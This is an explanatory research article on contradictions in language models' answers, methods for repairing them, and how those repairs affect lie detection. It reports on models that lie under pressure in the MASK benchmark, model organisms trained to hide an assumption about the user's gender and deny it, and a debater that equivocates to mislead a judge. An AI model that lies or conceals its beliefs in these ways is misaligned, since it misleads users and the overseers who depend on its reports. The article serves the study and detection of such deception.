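# Repairing inconsistent beliefs in language models, and what it does to lie detection

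## What it means for a model's answers to contradict each other

Language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give answers that cannot all be true together. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*. Macaw, a question-answering model, affirms that sparrows are birds and that birds have feet, but denies that sparrows have feet. Nobody had asked the model to deceive, and each answer alone looks like an ordinary reply, so the contradiction shows only when someone compares all three.

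Such contradictions make models less reliable, and researchers have developed several families of methods to remove them. Contradictions can also help an investigator catch a lie, so these methods matter for lie detection too, which their developers mostly did not have in mind.

### Stated beliefs

A stated belief is a claim that a model affirms or denies in reply to a question, together with the probability it gives to that answer. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) represent it in *BeliefBank* as a sentence, a true-or-false label and a strength between 0 and 1, so ("a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9) means that the model affirms the sentence fairly confidently. This definition covers only the model's outputs and leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as a belief. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) make the same reservation about the probabilities they collect in *Dutch Books for Language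 Models*.

Some evidence suggests that a model's stated beliefs help predict its behavior. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about cases in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the forecasting of social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test a patient. They fitted a statistical model with one hidden number per case, representing a degree of belief, and used it to predict held-out answers. For the most capable models, the predictions were good, and the answer to a single plain request for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of the full set of answers. Weaker models changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a threshold.

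A model's stated belief still depends on the context. In two models that Smolin and Wilder examined more closely, about half the variation in stated probabilities for a given case came from the reasoning text that each run produced before giving its answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role, so a model that answers differently in two contexts may not have changed its mind in any ordinary sense.

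### Consistency checks and the violation rate

A consistency check is a set of questions whose answers must be related in a known way. The simplest kind uses negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) gives the example that a model that agrees that cats are mammals must also agree when the claim is negated twice. In a paraphrase check, the same question is worded differently ("Are eagles birds?", "Is an eagle a type of bird?"), and the answers should match. An implication check applies a rule in one direction, such as "if a poodle is a dog, then a poodle has a tail." A mutual exclusion check uses claims that cannot both be true, such as that an animal is a bird and that it is a fish. Kassner and colleagues assembled about 2,600 implication and exclusion rules and gave each a weight, because everyday rules have exceptions.

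When a model answers with probabilities, its answers can also contradict each other by breaking the laws of probability. In one unusually bad case from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one band, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighbouring band, and 0.8167 that it would fall in one or the other. The first two add up to only 0.7833. Anyone able to bet at those prices could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one and keep the difference of about 0.033 whatever the stock did. Economists call this a Dutch book. The same laws apply when the questions are asked in separate conversations. As *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, "rain and cold" cannot be more likely than "rain", no matter when or where someone asks.

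The violation rate is the share of applicable checks that a model's answers fail:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of applicable checks that fail}}{\text{number of applicable checks}}$$

An implication check applies only if the model affirms the premise. If a model denies that a poodle is a dog, its answer about whether a poodle has a tail can't violate the rule that dogs have tails. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, introduced two measures, one that divides violations by the number of applicable cases and a cruder one that divides them by all examples. The two can differ widely. They trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and tested it on the rule that if A contradicts B, then B contradicts A. BERT broke this rule on 18.6% of all sentence pairs, but on 60.3% of the pairs where it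 had found a contradiction in at least one direction. A model can lower the cruder figure by rarely affirming the premise. On the stricter measure, Mitchell and colleagues found violation rates of 16.5% and 12.9% for two sizes of Macaw, using rules collected by Kassner and colleagues.

More recent models do far better than older ones on some checks but not on others, so a violation rate means little without a description of the checks used. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, broke the rain-and-cold rule between 0% and 10% of the time, but failed 28% to 33% of checks on dose-response monotonicity, the requirement that an estimate keep moving in one direction as the dose rises. Gu and Chen wrote 350 questions and four logical rewordings of each. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but got all five versions right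 in only 60.3% of cases. The larger GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy on the originals and got all five versions right in 86.6% of cases. Turning a sentence into the passive voice had little effect on the smaller model, but replacing "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P" led to errors. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and found none fully coherent, although the best and the worst differed by a factor of about 100.

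### Why training leaves contradictions in place

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the problem to the way developers specify what they want from a model. Supervised training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

that is, to make the desired answer *y* to each question *x* in the dataset *D* as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning replaces the desired answer with a reward, but it too usually scores each response separately. Neither objective contains a term that compares the answer to one question with the answer to another. If the data cover sparrows and birds but never a sparrow's feet, nothing in the objective penalises the wrong "no".

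Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may still emerge as a by-product of training when the data are regular and broad enough. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that adding labelled data improves consistency only slowly. When they increased BERT's labelled examples from 5% to 100% of the training sets, violations of the symmetry rule fell from 25.3% to 18.1% of all pairs, while violations of a rule linking three sentences barely changed. A version trained on 1% of the labels with a direct penalty for contradictions was much more consistent than one trained on all the labels without the penalty.

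Models may contradict themselves partly because of how they store facts. A model that learns "A is B" often cannot supply "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that training a simplified model only on the forward statement gives the right reverse answer no advantage over the wrong ones. Other training objectives can mitigate the failure. But when Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of models trained with such objectives in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, the models still appeared to store the two directions of a fact separately. If related facts are stored separately, correcting one may not correct the other.

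Models usually choose their words with some randomness, but this causes less of their inconsistency than one might expect. *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency* (Raj, Rosati and Majumdar, 2022) found that the randomness made older models markedly less consistent across paraphrases. However, when Andrews and Sarkar put each question five times to a newer model, GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of its answers were identical all five times, and averaging the repeats removed little of the incoherence. At least in that model, the contradictions persist when the questions are repeated.

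That result also helps distinguish the subject from a technique with a similar name. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample many lines of reasoning on one problem and take the most common final answer. With 40 samples per problem, the method raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B model on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The vote compares many answers to one question, whereas a consistency check compares answers to different questions. If a model denied that sparrows have feet in all 40 samples, the vote would return that denial. However, Mitchell and colleagues and Pres and colleagues both use "self-consistency" to mean agreement across questions, and *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds many narrow definitions of consistency that sometimes conflict.

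### Consistency, accuracy and lying

Suppose a model affirms that a swallow is a fish, affirms that a swallow has gills, and denies that a swallow is a bird. All three answers are false, but they pass every check applied to them, because fish have gills and nothing is both a fish and a bird. Such a set of answers is a consistent false story. A true answer, such as that swallows have feathers, would contradict it. So if the rule behind a check is sound, a contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but agreement does not show that any answer is right. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, a forecast that is absurd but perfectly coherent.

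Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their fifteen models. Raj and colleagues found almost no correlation, but they were comparing questions within a single small model, and their questions came from TruthfulQA, a test on which models often repeat popular misconceptions. The two findings are compatible. Better models tend to be both more accurate and more coherent, but a model's consistency on one group of questions is only weak evidence that those particular answers are true.

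Some benchmarks build accuracy into their measure of consistency. Gu and Chen count a group of questions as consistent only if the model gets every version right, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in a measure they use for questions about images. This is reasonable for testing reliability but less suitable for studying lies, because false answers that agree with each other fail just as contradictory answers do.

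A model lies when it makes a false statement that it represents as false, and makes an honest error when it represents the false statement as true. The same sentence can be either. "A swallow has gills" is an error if the model represents swallows as fish, and a lie if it does not. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) observes that lying is easy to conflate with hallucination, the usual name for fluent falsehoods that a model produces without any aim to mislead. Contradiction does not distinguish lies from errors, because the sparrow answers contradict each other without any deceit, and a model that lies may not contradict itself.

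Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure lying and inaccuracy separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They give the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide, and record its statement *S*. Then they ask about the same fact three times without pressure, adding two indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and take a stable reply as the model's belief *B*. They count a mismatch between *S* and *B* as a lie, and a mismatch between *B* and the truth as inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show that honesty can fall as accuracy rises.

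If the answers a model gives without pressure disagree with one another, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and do not count a lie. Cases where the model is honestly inconsistent are therefore excluded before the test for lying.

### Where a repair can act

A repair can change a model's answers or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Kassner and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both change the answers and leave the original model as it was. Their systems collect the model's answers, look for contradictions and overrule some of the answers. ConCoRD, the method of Mitchell and colleagues, uses a second model to estimate which answers conflict. Kassner and colleagues avoided changing the weights partly because further training needs expensive data and can damage a model's performance on other tasks.

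Repairs that change a model's weights add a reward for consistent answers to its training. Pres and colleagues propose a general form in which a function scores a group of related answers, giving 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not, and training maximises this score together with the ordinary objective. Without the ordinary objective, a model could get the highest score by hedging on every question, since it would never contradict itself.

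Where the repair is made is likely to matter for lie detection. A correction applied after the model answers leaves the raw answers available for inspection, while training changes the system that might later lie. Pres and colleagues expect deceptive strategies to become harder to sustain as the checks multiply, but they concede that consistent behaviour does not guarantee honesty, since a model could achieve it through a policy that is coherent and unfaithful. A model that is trying to answer truthfully still fails some checks, and a liar's contradictions have to stand out against this honest noise floor. Lowering the floor should make the liar easier to detect, unless the same repair also makes the lies more consistent.

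## How contradictions expose a lie and honest errors hide it

### How one lie leads to others

Suppose a model represents swallows as birds but tells a questioner that a swallow is a fish, and the questioner then asks whether swallows have gills. If the model says yes, it tells a second lie. If it says no, its answers together contradict the rule that fish have gills. It faces the same choice if asked whether a swallow is a bird, and each further lie has implications that the questioner can ask about. But the model can truthfully say that a swallow is an animal without contradicting the lie, because fish are animals too. A check can expose a lie only if the lie implies something that the model represents as false.

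These consequences can appear in tasks that don't look like factual questions. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a model organism (a model with a deliberately trained fault) to assume that its user is a woman and to deny this when asked. When the user asked it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar marks the speaker's gender, the model used the feminine forms. When the user asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. One translation is weak evidence, because French forces a choice, but a consistent preference for the feminine would be hard to reconcile with the denial.

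A liar can also avoid a visible contradiction by using a word in two senses. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, raise this problem for debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a question before a judge. If a debater breaks an argument into subclaims and the judge examines only the last one, the debater can make an invalid argument look valid by defining a term differently from one subclaim to the next. Some forms of debate include cross-examination, which penalises such shifts, but the form their proposal is based on does not.

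### Telling two violation rates apart

Honest models fail checks too, so a single contradiction rarely shows whether a model is lying. The questioner has to decide whether a set of answers reflects the honest noise floor, *h*, or the liar's violation rate, *l*. One simple procedure is to apply *n* checks and suspect a lie if the share that fail exceeds a cut-off *c*.

If the checks are independent and *n* is fairly large, the share of failures for an honest model follows roughly a normal distribution, with mean *h* and standard deviation √(*h*(1−*h*)/*n*). A normal variable lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 5% of the time. To accuse an honest model falsely in only 5% of cases, the questioner therefore sets

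$$c = h + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}.$$

By the same reasoning, a liar escapes 5% of the time when

$$c = l - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{l(1-l)}{n}}.$$

Both conditions hold at once when the two expressions for *c* are equal. Solving for *n* gives the number of checks required:

$$n = \frac{\left[1.645\left(\sqrt{h(1-h)}+\sqrt{l(1-l)}\right)\right]^2}{(l-h)^2}.$$

If *h* is 16.5%, the rate Mitchell and colleagues measured for one size of Macaw, and *l* is 30%, the questioner needs about 102 checks. An honest model would fail about 17 of them on average and a liar about 31, and the cut-off falls at about 23. The 30% is only an illustration, because measuring a liar's violation rate requires a model known to be lying, and such models are hard to find. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed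 to be lying about.

Now suppose a repair lowers *h* to 8.0%, as Mitchell and colleagues did with ConCoRD. If *l* stays at 30%, the questioner needs about 30 checks. But if the repair also removes the liar's contradictions in the same proportion, *l* falls to about 14.5% and the questioner needs about 245. Repair makes detection easier only if *l* stays above roughly 19%. So *l* can fall by up to about 11 points without making detection harder, more than the 8.5-point fall in *h*, because lower rates vary less from one sample to the next.

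The formula is an approximation, and a rough one when there are few checks. With 30 checks, rates of 8% and 30%, and a cut-off of five failures, the exact probabilities are 8.7% for a false alarm and 3.0% for a miss. Raising the cut-off to six failures changes these to 2.9% and 7.7%.

The formula squares the gap between the two rates, so including checks that have nothing to do with the lie sharply increases the number needed. Suppose half the checks in the first example bear on the lie and the other half fail at the honest rate. An overall *l* of 30% then means the liar fails 43.5% of the relevant half. If only a quarter of the checks were relevant, *l* would drop to about 23%, and the questioner would need about 374 checks instead of 102. A questioner who suspects a particular answer does better to ask about its consequences than to test the model's consistency in general.

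### How inconsistent recent models are

Macaw is an old model, and recent models vary widely in how often they contradict themselves through honest error. In one of Gu and Chen's rewording tests, which replaced "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P", GPT-5.4-mini failed 27.6% of the checks, while o4-mini, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, failed 1.4%. These figures slightly overstate how often the models contradict themselves, because a check also counts as failed when the model gets both versions wrong.

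Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, measured comparable rates for probabilities. For 160 texts, each fitting exactly one of three labels, they asked in separate queries whether a given label applied and whether it did not. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model. They read Qwen's probabilities in two ways, from the weight it gave to "yes" as its next word and from a number it wrote out. One measure counts the pairs of answers in which both probabilities fall on the same side of 0.5, meaning the model accepts or rejects both a claim and its negation.

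The table lists these rates with the number of checks the formula would require if lying raised each rate by 13.5 percentage points, the same gap as in the Macaw example. This gap is an assumption, and the counts are roughest for the lowest rates.

| Model | Check | Honest violation rate | Checks needed | Rate measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | "If not Q then not P" | 1.4% | 33 | Gu and Chen |
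| GPT-5.4 | "If not Q then not P" | 6.2% | 61 | Gu and Chen |
| GPT-5.4-mini | "If not Q then not P" | 27.6% | 131 | Gu and Chen |
| Jev | Claim and its negation | 6.7% | 63 | Li, He and Li |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | Claim and its negation | 11.9% | 86 | Li, He and Li |
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-word probability | Claim and its negation | 41.7% | 146 | Li, He and Li |

The two Qwen rows come from the same model and the same questions. Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when its answers were read from the next word. When it wrote out probabilities instead, it more often accepted both. An investigator who used one method to measure how often an honest model contradicts itself, and the other to test a model suspected of lying, could mistake the difference between the methods for a lie.

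The floor also depends on how sure the model is. The sum of Jev's probabilities for a claim and its negation differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated queries would explain. The average gap was 0.142 when Jev's answer was close to even and 0.018 when it was confident. Qwen's next-word probabilities did not become more consistent as confidence rose. For a model like Jev, lies must be compared with honest answers to questions about which the model is equally unsure.

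Some of this inconsistency may be sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic. Li, He and Li did not test paraphrases, but "not X" and "Y or Z" meant the same thing in their study, and Jev's probabilities for the two differed by about as much as its negation errors. However, *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a study of simulated opinions, reports that the mismatch between complementary answers was larger than the effect of paraphrase for every model tested. Even so, when the models could see evidence, 215 of 288 pairs from a Qwen model and 210 of 288 from a Llama model matched exactly.

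Models' probabilities also often violate logical implication. If each text has only one label, "the label is A" implies "the label is not B", so the first should never be more probable than the second. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4% of checks, and Qwen's next-word probabilities did so in 14.5%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

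Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the profit that a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. To make the model's probabilities coherent, at least one would have to change by this amount, but none would have to change by more. The average was 0.002 (about 0.2 percentage points) for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 (about 20 points) for Mistral Small 3.2.

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, or when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark, such as that the requester had drunk coffee that morning. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. Asking everything together therefore reduces the incoherence of honest answers, but it also lets a liar see every question before answering any of them.

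### Correlated checks and rare lies

The formula assumes the checks are independent, but real failures come in clusters, sometimes around a particular wording. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that 21 of 29 models scored at least 10 points lower on questions of the form "does it not follow" than on other negated questions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the drop was 60 points or more. A questioner who often used that phrase would get many contradictions from an honest model.

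Failures can also cluster by topic. When Gu and Chen raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, the model became more consistent in three of seven question categories and stayed the same in three others. But in the remaining category, 250 questions about "all" and "some", it wrongly answered "cannot be determined" 119 times. The share of question groups in that category where it answered every version correctly fell from 92% to 20%. One habit produced all 119 wrong answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 119 unrelated errors would be. Repeating a question adds even less evidence, given how rarely GPT-OSS-120B changed its answers.

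If checks come in groups of *m*, and failures within a group have a correlation of *r*, the questioner needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many checks as if they were independent. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the number rises 2.8-fold, from 102 in the first example to about 286. If every pair of checks has a correlation of *r*, no number of checks can provide more evidence than 1/*r* independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, that limit is ten, which is too few for any of the cases above. Some correlation is hard to avoid when all the checks concern the same suspected lie, but varying the wording and the type of rule should reduce it.

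When lies are rare, even a test with low error rates can make mostly false accusations. Suppose one conversation in 100 contains a lie, and an investigator screens 10,000 conversations with 5% false alarms and 5% misses. The test catches 95 of the 100 lies but also raises 495 false alarms, so only about 16% of its accusations are correct. To raise that share to about 91%, the investigator would have to cut false alarms to 0.1%. In the formula, 3.09 then replaces 1.645 in front of the honest term, and the number of checks in the Macaw example rises from 102 to about 198. With *h* at 8.0% and *l* still at 30%, the investigator would need only about 52 checks. A lower honest floor is therefore still useful when lies are rare, as long as the liar's rate does not fall with it.

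### Detectors built on patterns across answers

A detector can also learn from examples how a model answers after it has lied, without using logical rules. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) built an early detector of this kind in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. They counted a wrong answer as a lie if the model correctly answered the same question under an ordinary prompt. After a suspected lie, they asked 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it. Of these, 24 concerned lying itself ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), 10 concerned simple facts, and 14 were ambiguous or meaningless, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question from the same point in the conversation, so that no answer could influence the next. A logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, converted the 48 answers into a probability that the model had lied. They used 1,280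 lies and 1,280 truthful answers from GPT-3.5, keeping 30% for testing.

The detector's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC averaged above 0.99 on topics missing from the training data. It was 0.76 on role-played scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as selling an unhealthy breed of dog. It was 0.42 when the user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, although using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its answers raised this to 0.74.

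Unlike counting contradictions, the detector could tell some lies from honest errors. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced a truthful model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying. It seems to have detected a model's disposition to keep lying, since its output correlated at between 0.84 and 0.96 with how often the model lied in its next answers. It therefore gave false alarms when a prompt had prepared the model to lie but the model had not yet lied, and it missed lies when the model was told to be truthful from then on. The best cut-off also differed between settings, and finding it required labelled examples of lies.

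Cooney and colleagues tested a version of this detector on recent models, with 50 questions and a cut-off that classed 1% of ordinary replies as lies. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly. The median was 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie, but 0.50, the same as guessing, on 13 model organisms they had trained to lie. The cut-off explains part of this drop, since the AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell less, from 0.93 to 0.62. The kind of lie also explains part of it, since a detector that learns from one kind of liar may miss another. The detector also did badly when a prompt, without any training, told a model to hide its assumption about the user's gender.

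Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception where nothing in the prompt encouraged it. They gave 16 models lists of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres", with the rule that contact passes along a chain, and asked whether the first person could reach the last. In some lists the chain was complete, and in others one link was missing. After each broken chain, they asked a second question about a stretch half as long that included the same gap. Their "deceptive behavior score" is the probability that a model gets the long question wrong and the short one right:

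$$\delta = \Pr(\text{long answer wrong and short answer right}).$$

Their "deceptive intention score" compares accuracy on complete and broken chains of the same length:

$$\rho = \log\frac{\Pr(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{complete chain})}{\Pr(\text{"no"} \mid \text{broken chain})}.$$

A positive ρ means the model tends to invent links, and a negative ρ means it tends to overlook them. The researchers also asked every question in reverse ("cannot contact") and combined the two results to cancel out any preference for the word "yes". For most models, both scores rose as the chains grew longer, and models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other.

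Wu and colleagues concede that neither score alone is enough to show deception. A high δ could come from a model that cannot follow long chains and guesses, and a high ρ could come from a consistent mistake. They argue that high values of both are strong evidence of deception, because guesses should not lean in one direction and a consistent mistake should affect the short question too. But a model might follow short chains correctly and answer "yes" whenever a chain is too long for it to follow. It would score high on both measures, and higher still on longer chains, without representing any of its answers as false.

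Other results in the same study also fit the explanation that the model made an honest error. When the researchers added a prompt saying that they had a strong intuition that a path existed, which gave the model a reason to invent one, ρ moved towards invention but δ hardly changed. The length of the chain affected contradictions far more than the incentive did. Two Qwen3 models stated no intention to deceive in their written reasoning. In one case, the model listed a missing link as one of the facts it had been given and carried on. On broken chains of 40 names where the two answers conflicted, the reasoning was about 6,500 characters long before the wrong answer to the long question and about 24,900 before the right answer to the short one. Wu and colleagues interpret this difference as a shortcut that leads to deception, but a shortcut that simply fails would produce the same difference.

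The scores therefore cannot distinguish lying from honest errors on hard questions. If the failures are honest, δ is closely related to the honest noise floor and shows how steeply that floor can rise with difficulty. With only ten names, δ was 0.000 for o4-mini, 0.280 for GPT-4o and 0.617 for GPT-4.1-mini. An investigator who measured the floor on easy questions and then questioned GPT-4.1-mini about chains like these would probably mistake its errors in following the chain for lies.

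## Belief graphs and constraint solvers: BeliefBank and REFLEX

BeliefBank, which Kassner and colleagues built in 2021, corrects a model's answers using hand-collected rules. Its 2023 successor, REFLEX, gets the rules from the model itself. Both leave the model unchanged, so it will still make the same mistakes when someone questions it directly.

### How BeliefBank revises answers

BeliefBank uses Macaw, the model that answered that sparrows don't have feet. It queries Macaw with yes-or-no questions about an entity, such as a poodle, and stores each answer with the model's confidence in it.

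The rules come mainly from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. Kassner and colleagues picked 121 general concepts, turned facts about them into rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and removed the false ones by hand, leaving 1,836. They added 388 pairs of mutually exclusive categories, such as dogs and birds, assuming that neighbouring categories in a taxonomy do not overlap. They also wrote weaker backward rules, such as "if X has a tail, then X is a dog, a cat, or another listed animal with a tail". Without the backward rules, a program could satisfy every rule by answering no to everything.

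A constraint solver then looks for a better set of answers. It tries to break as few rules as possible, but also to overrule the model as little as possible, and BeliefBank puts a price on both. Suppose Macaw gave sentence *i* the label *l*ᵢ (true or false) with confidence *w*ᵢ, and rule *j* has weight *c*ⱼ. The solver chooses new labels *t* to minimise

$$\lambda\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}(t_i \neq l_i)\;+\;\sum_j c_j\,\mathbf{1}(t \text{ breaks rule } j),$$

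where **1** equals one if the condition in parentheses holds and zero otherwise. The first sum is the cost of overruling the model and the second is the cost of breaking rules. The number λ sets how heavily the model's confidence counts against the rules. Kassner and colleagues tuned λ and the rule weights on facts that they kept out of the test.

This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, in which the solver labels each statement true or false to maximize the total weight of satisfied constraints. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that also has hard constraints, which every solution must satisfy. BeliefBank has only soft constraints, including Macaw's own answers. The solver can break any of them, but a broken constraint's weight doesn't count toward the total.

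### A worked example

Suppose Macaw answers yes to three questions about swallows: whether a swallow is a bird (confidence 0.7), whether it is a fish (0.9) and whether it has feathers (0.8). The rule that birds have feathers has a weight of 0.8, and the backward rule, that anything with feathers is a bird, has a weight of 0.6. "Bird" and "fish" exclude each other, which counts as two rules of weight 0.8, one in each direction. Both fail together, at a cost of 1.6. With λ set to 1, the eight possible assignments cost:

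| Bird | Fish | Feathers | Cost of overruling Macaw | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | 0 | **0.9** |
| yes | no | no | 1.7 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| no | yes | no | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| no | no | yes | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| no | no | no | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

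The solver picks the third row and changes "fish" to no, even though Macaw's confidence in that answer was higher than in either of the other two. The answer about feathers determines this choice, because rejecting "bird" would mean either breaking the backward rule or also rejecting "feathers". Without the question about feathers, the solver would have rejected "bird" at a penalty of 0.7, which would have removed the contradiction but introduced an error.

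The result also depends on the other answers being right. If Macaw had denied with a confidence of 0.8 that swallows have feathers, the assignment with the lowest penalty would be "no, yes, no", with a penalty of 0.7. The solver would have turned a contradiction into a consistent set of false answers, in which a swallow is a fish without feathers. It uses only the confidences and the rules, so it treats a confident lie the same way as a confident mistake.

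The result also depends on λ. If λ were 2, the correct repair would incur a penalty of 1.8, more than the 1.6 for leaving the contradiction alone, so the solver would change nothing.

Kassner and colleagues describe a real repair of this kind. Macaw's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. Marking "plant" false would have conflicted with several other answers, including that a pine is a tree, so the solver marked "vertebrate" false.

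### Asking again with stored beliefs

BeliefBank's second mechanism adds stored beliefs to the prompt to get a better answer from the model itself. Macaw answered yes when Kassner and colleagues asked whether swallows have gills, but no when they put "Swallows are not fish" before the question.

BeliefBank adds three beliefs to each question. It selects them either at random from the beliefs about the same entity or by using the rules to find the most relevant ones. For "Is a poodle an animal?", the second method identifies which stored beliefs would clash with a yes and which with a no. A no would clash with "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is a mammal", so both are good candidates for the prompt.

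The reminders contain only the model's earlier answers, so it is not obvious why they help. Kassner and colleagues suggest that a reminder may direct the model's attention to relevant facts or clarify an ambiguous word. For example, "A swallow has wings" makes clear that the question is about the bird.

A wrong reminder can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Macaw correctly answered yes when asked whether a poodle is a dog, but changed its answer to no after BeliefBank reminded it of an earlier mistake, "a poodle is not a mammal". An early error can spread to later answers in this way, so the order of the questions matters. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, give the same warning about chatbots that use their earlier answers as context.

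### What BeliefBank achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, adding the questions in ten equal batches. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of yes answers that are correct with the share of true facts that the model affirms. The table gives the results after the last batch.

| Set-up | Violation rate | Accuracy (F1) |
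|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 27.5% | 69.3 |
| Random reminders about the same entity | 27.7% | 77.8 |
| Relevant reminders | 19.0% | 79.5 |
| Solver | 4.0% | 85.8 |
| Solver and relevant reminders | 3.0% | 86.6 |

The solver removed about 85% of the violations. Some remained because every rule is soft, and breaking one sometimes carries a smaller penalty than changing the model's answer. Random reminders made the answers more accurate but no more consistent, so accuracy and consistency can improve separately even within one system. Mitchell and colleagues later measured lower violation rates for Macaw with rules from the same collection, but the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

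Macaw answered yes too often. It answered yes to about 98% of the true facts, but only about 54% of its yes answers were correct. One of the wrong ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that exclude one category from another are good at catching this kind of error.

The test also favoured the solver. Kassner and colleagues hand-labelled only the facts that no other fact implied, then used the rules to derive further labels. Answers that obeyed the rules were therefore more likely to match the labels, so the 16.5-point rise in F1 probably overstates what the solver would achieve against independent labels.

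In a small additional trial, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs (six on average) in the store after the first batch. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each two points higher than the corrections alone would have made them. Evidently, a few reliable answers can help the solver settle others.

### REFLEX: reasons and rules from the model itself

BeliefBank needs someone to write the rules. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, removed that requirement with REFLEX, which answers multiple-choice questions by building a belief graph. This graph is a network of statements joined by logical rules, and each statement and rule has a confidence score. REFLEX gets the statements, rules and scores from Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model that can both generate explanations and judge them.

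In one REFLEX example, the question is whether heating ice will change its chemical make-up, leave a puddle or make it even colder. REFLEX first turns each option into a statement, then asks the model for premises that together would imply it. For "heating ice will leave a puddle", the model produced "heating ice will cause the ice to melt" and "melting will result in a puddle".

A model can generate a premise that it would reject if asked about it, so REFLEX next prompts the model to judge whether each premise in its explanation is true and whether the premises together imply the conclusion. It records a confidence for each reply. It then searches for further premises that would imply each of these, to a depth of five levels. It also negates each statement and searches for premises that support the negation, so the graph includes arguments for and against each option.

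Two further kinds of rule complete the graph. The first links each statement to its negation, with a soft constraint that exactly one of them is true. The second covers multiple-choice options, with a hard constraint that at least one is true and a soft constraint that no more than one is.

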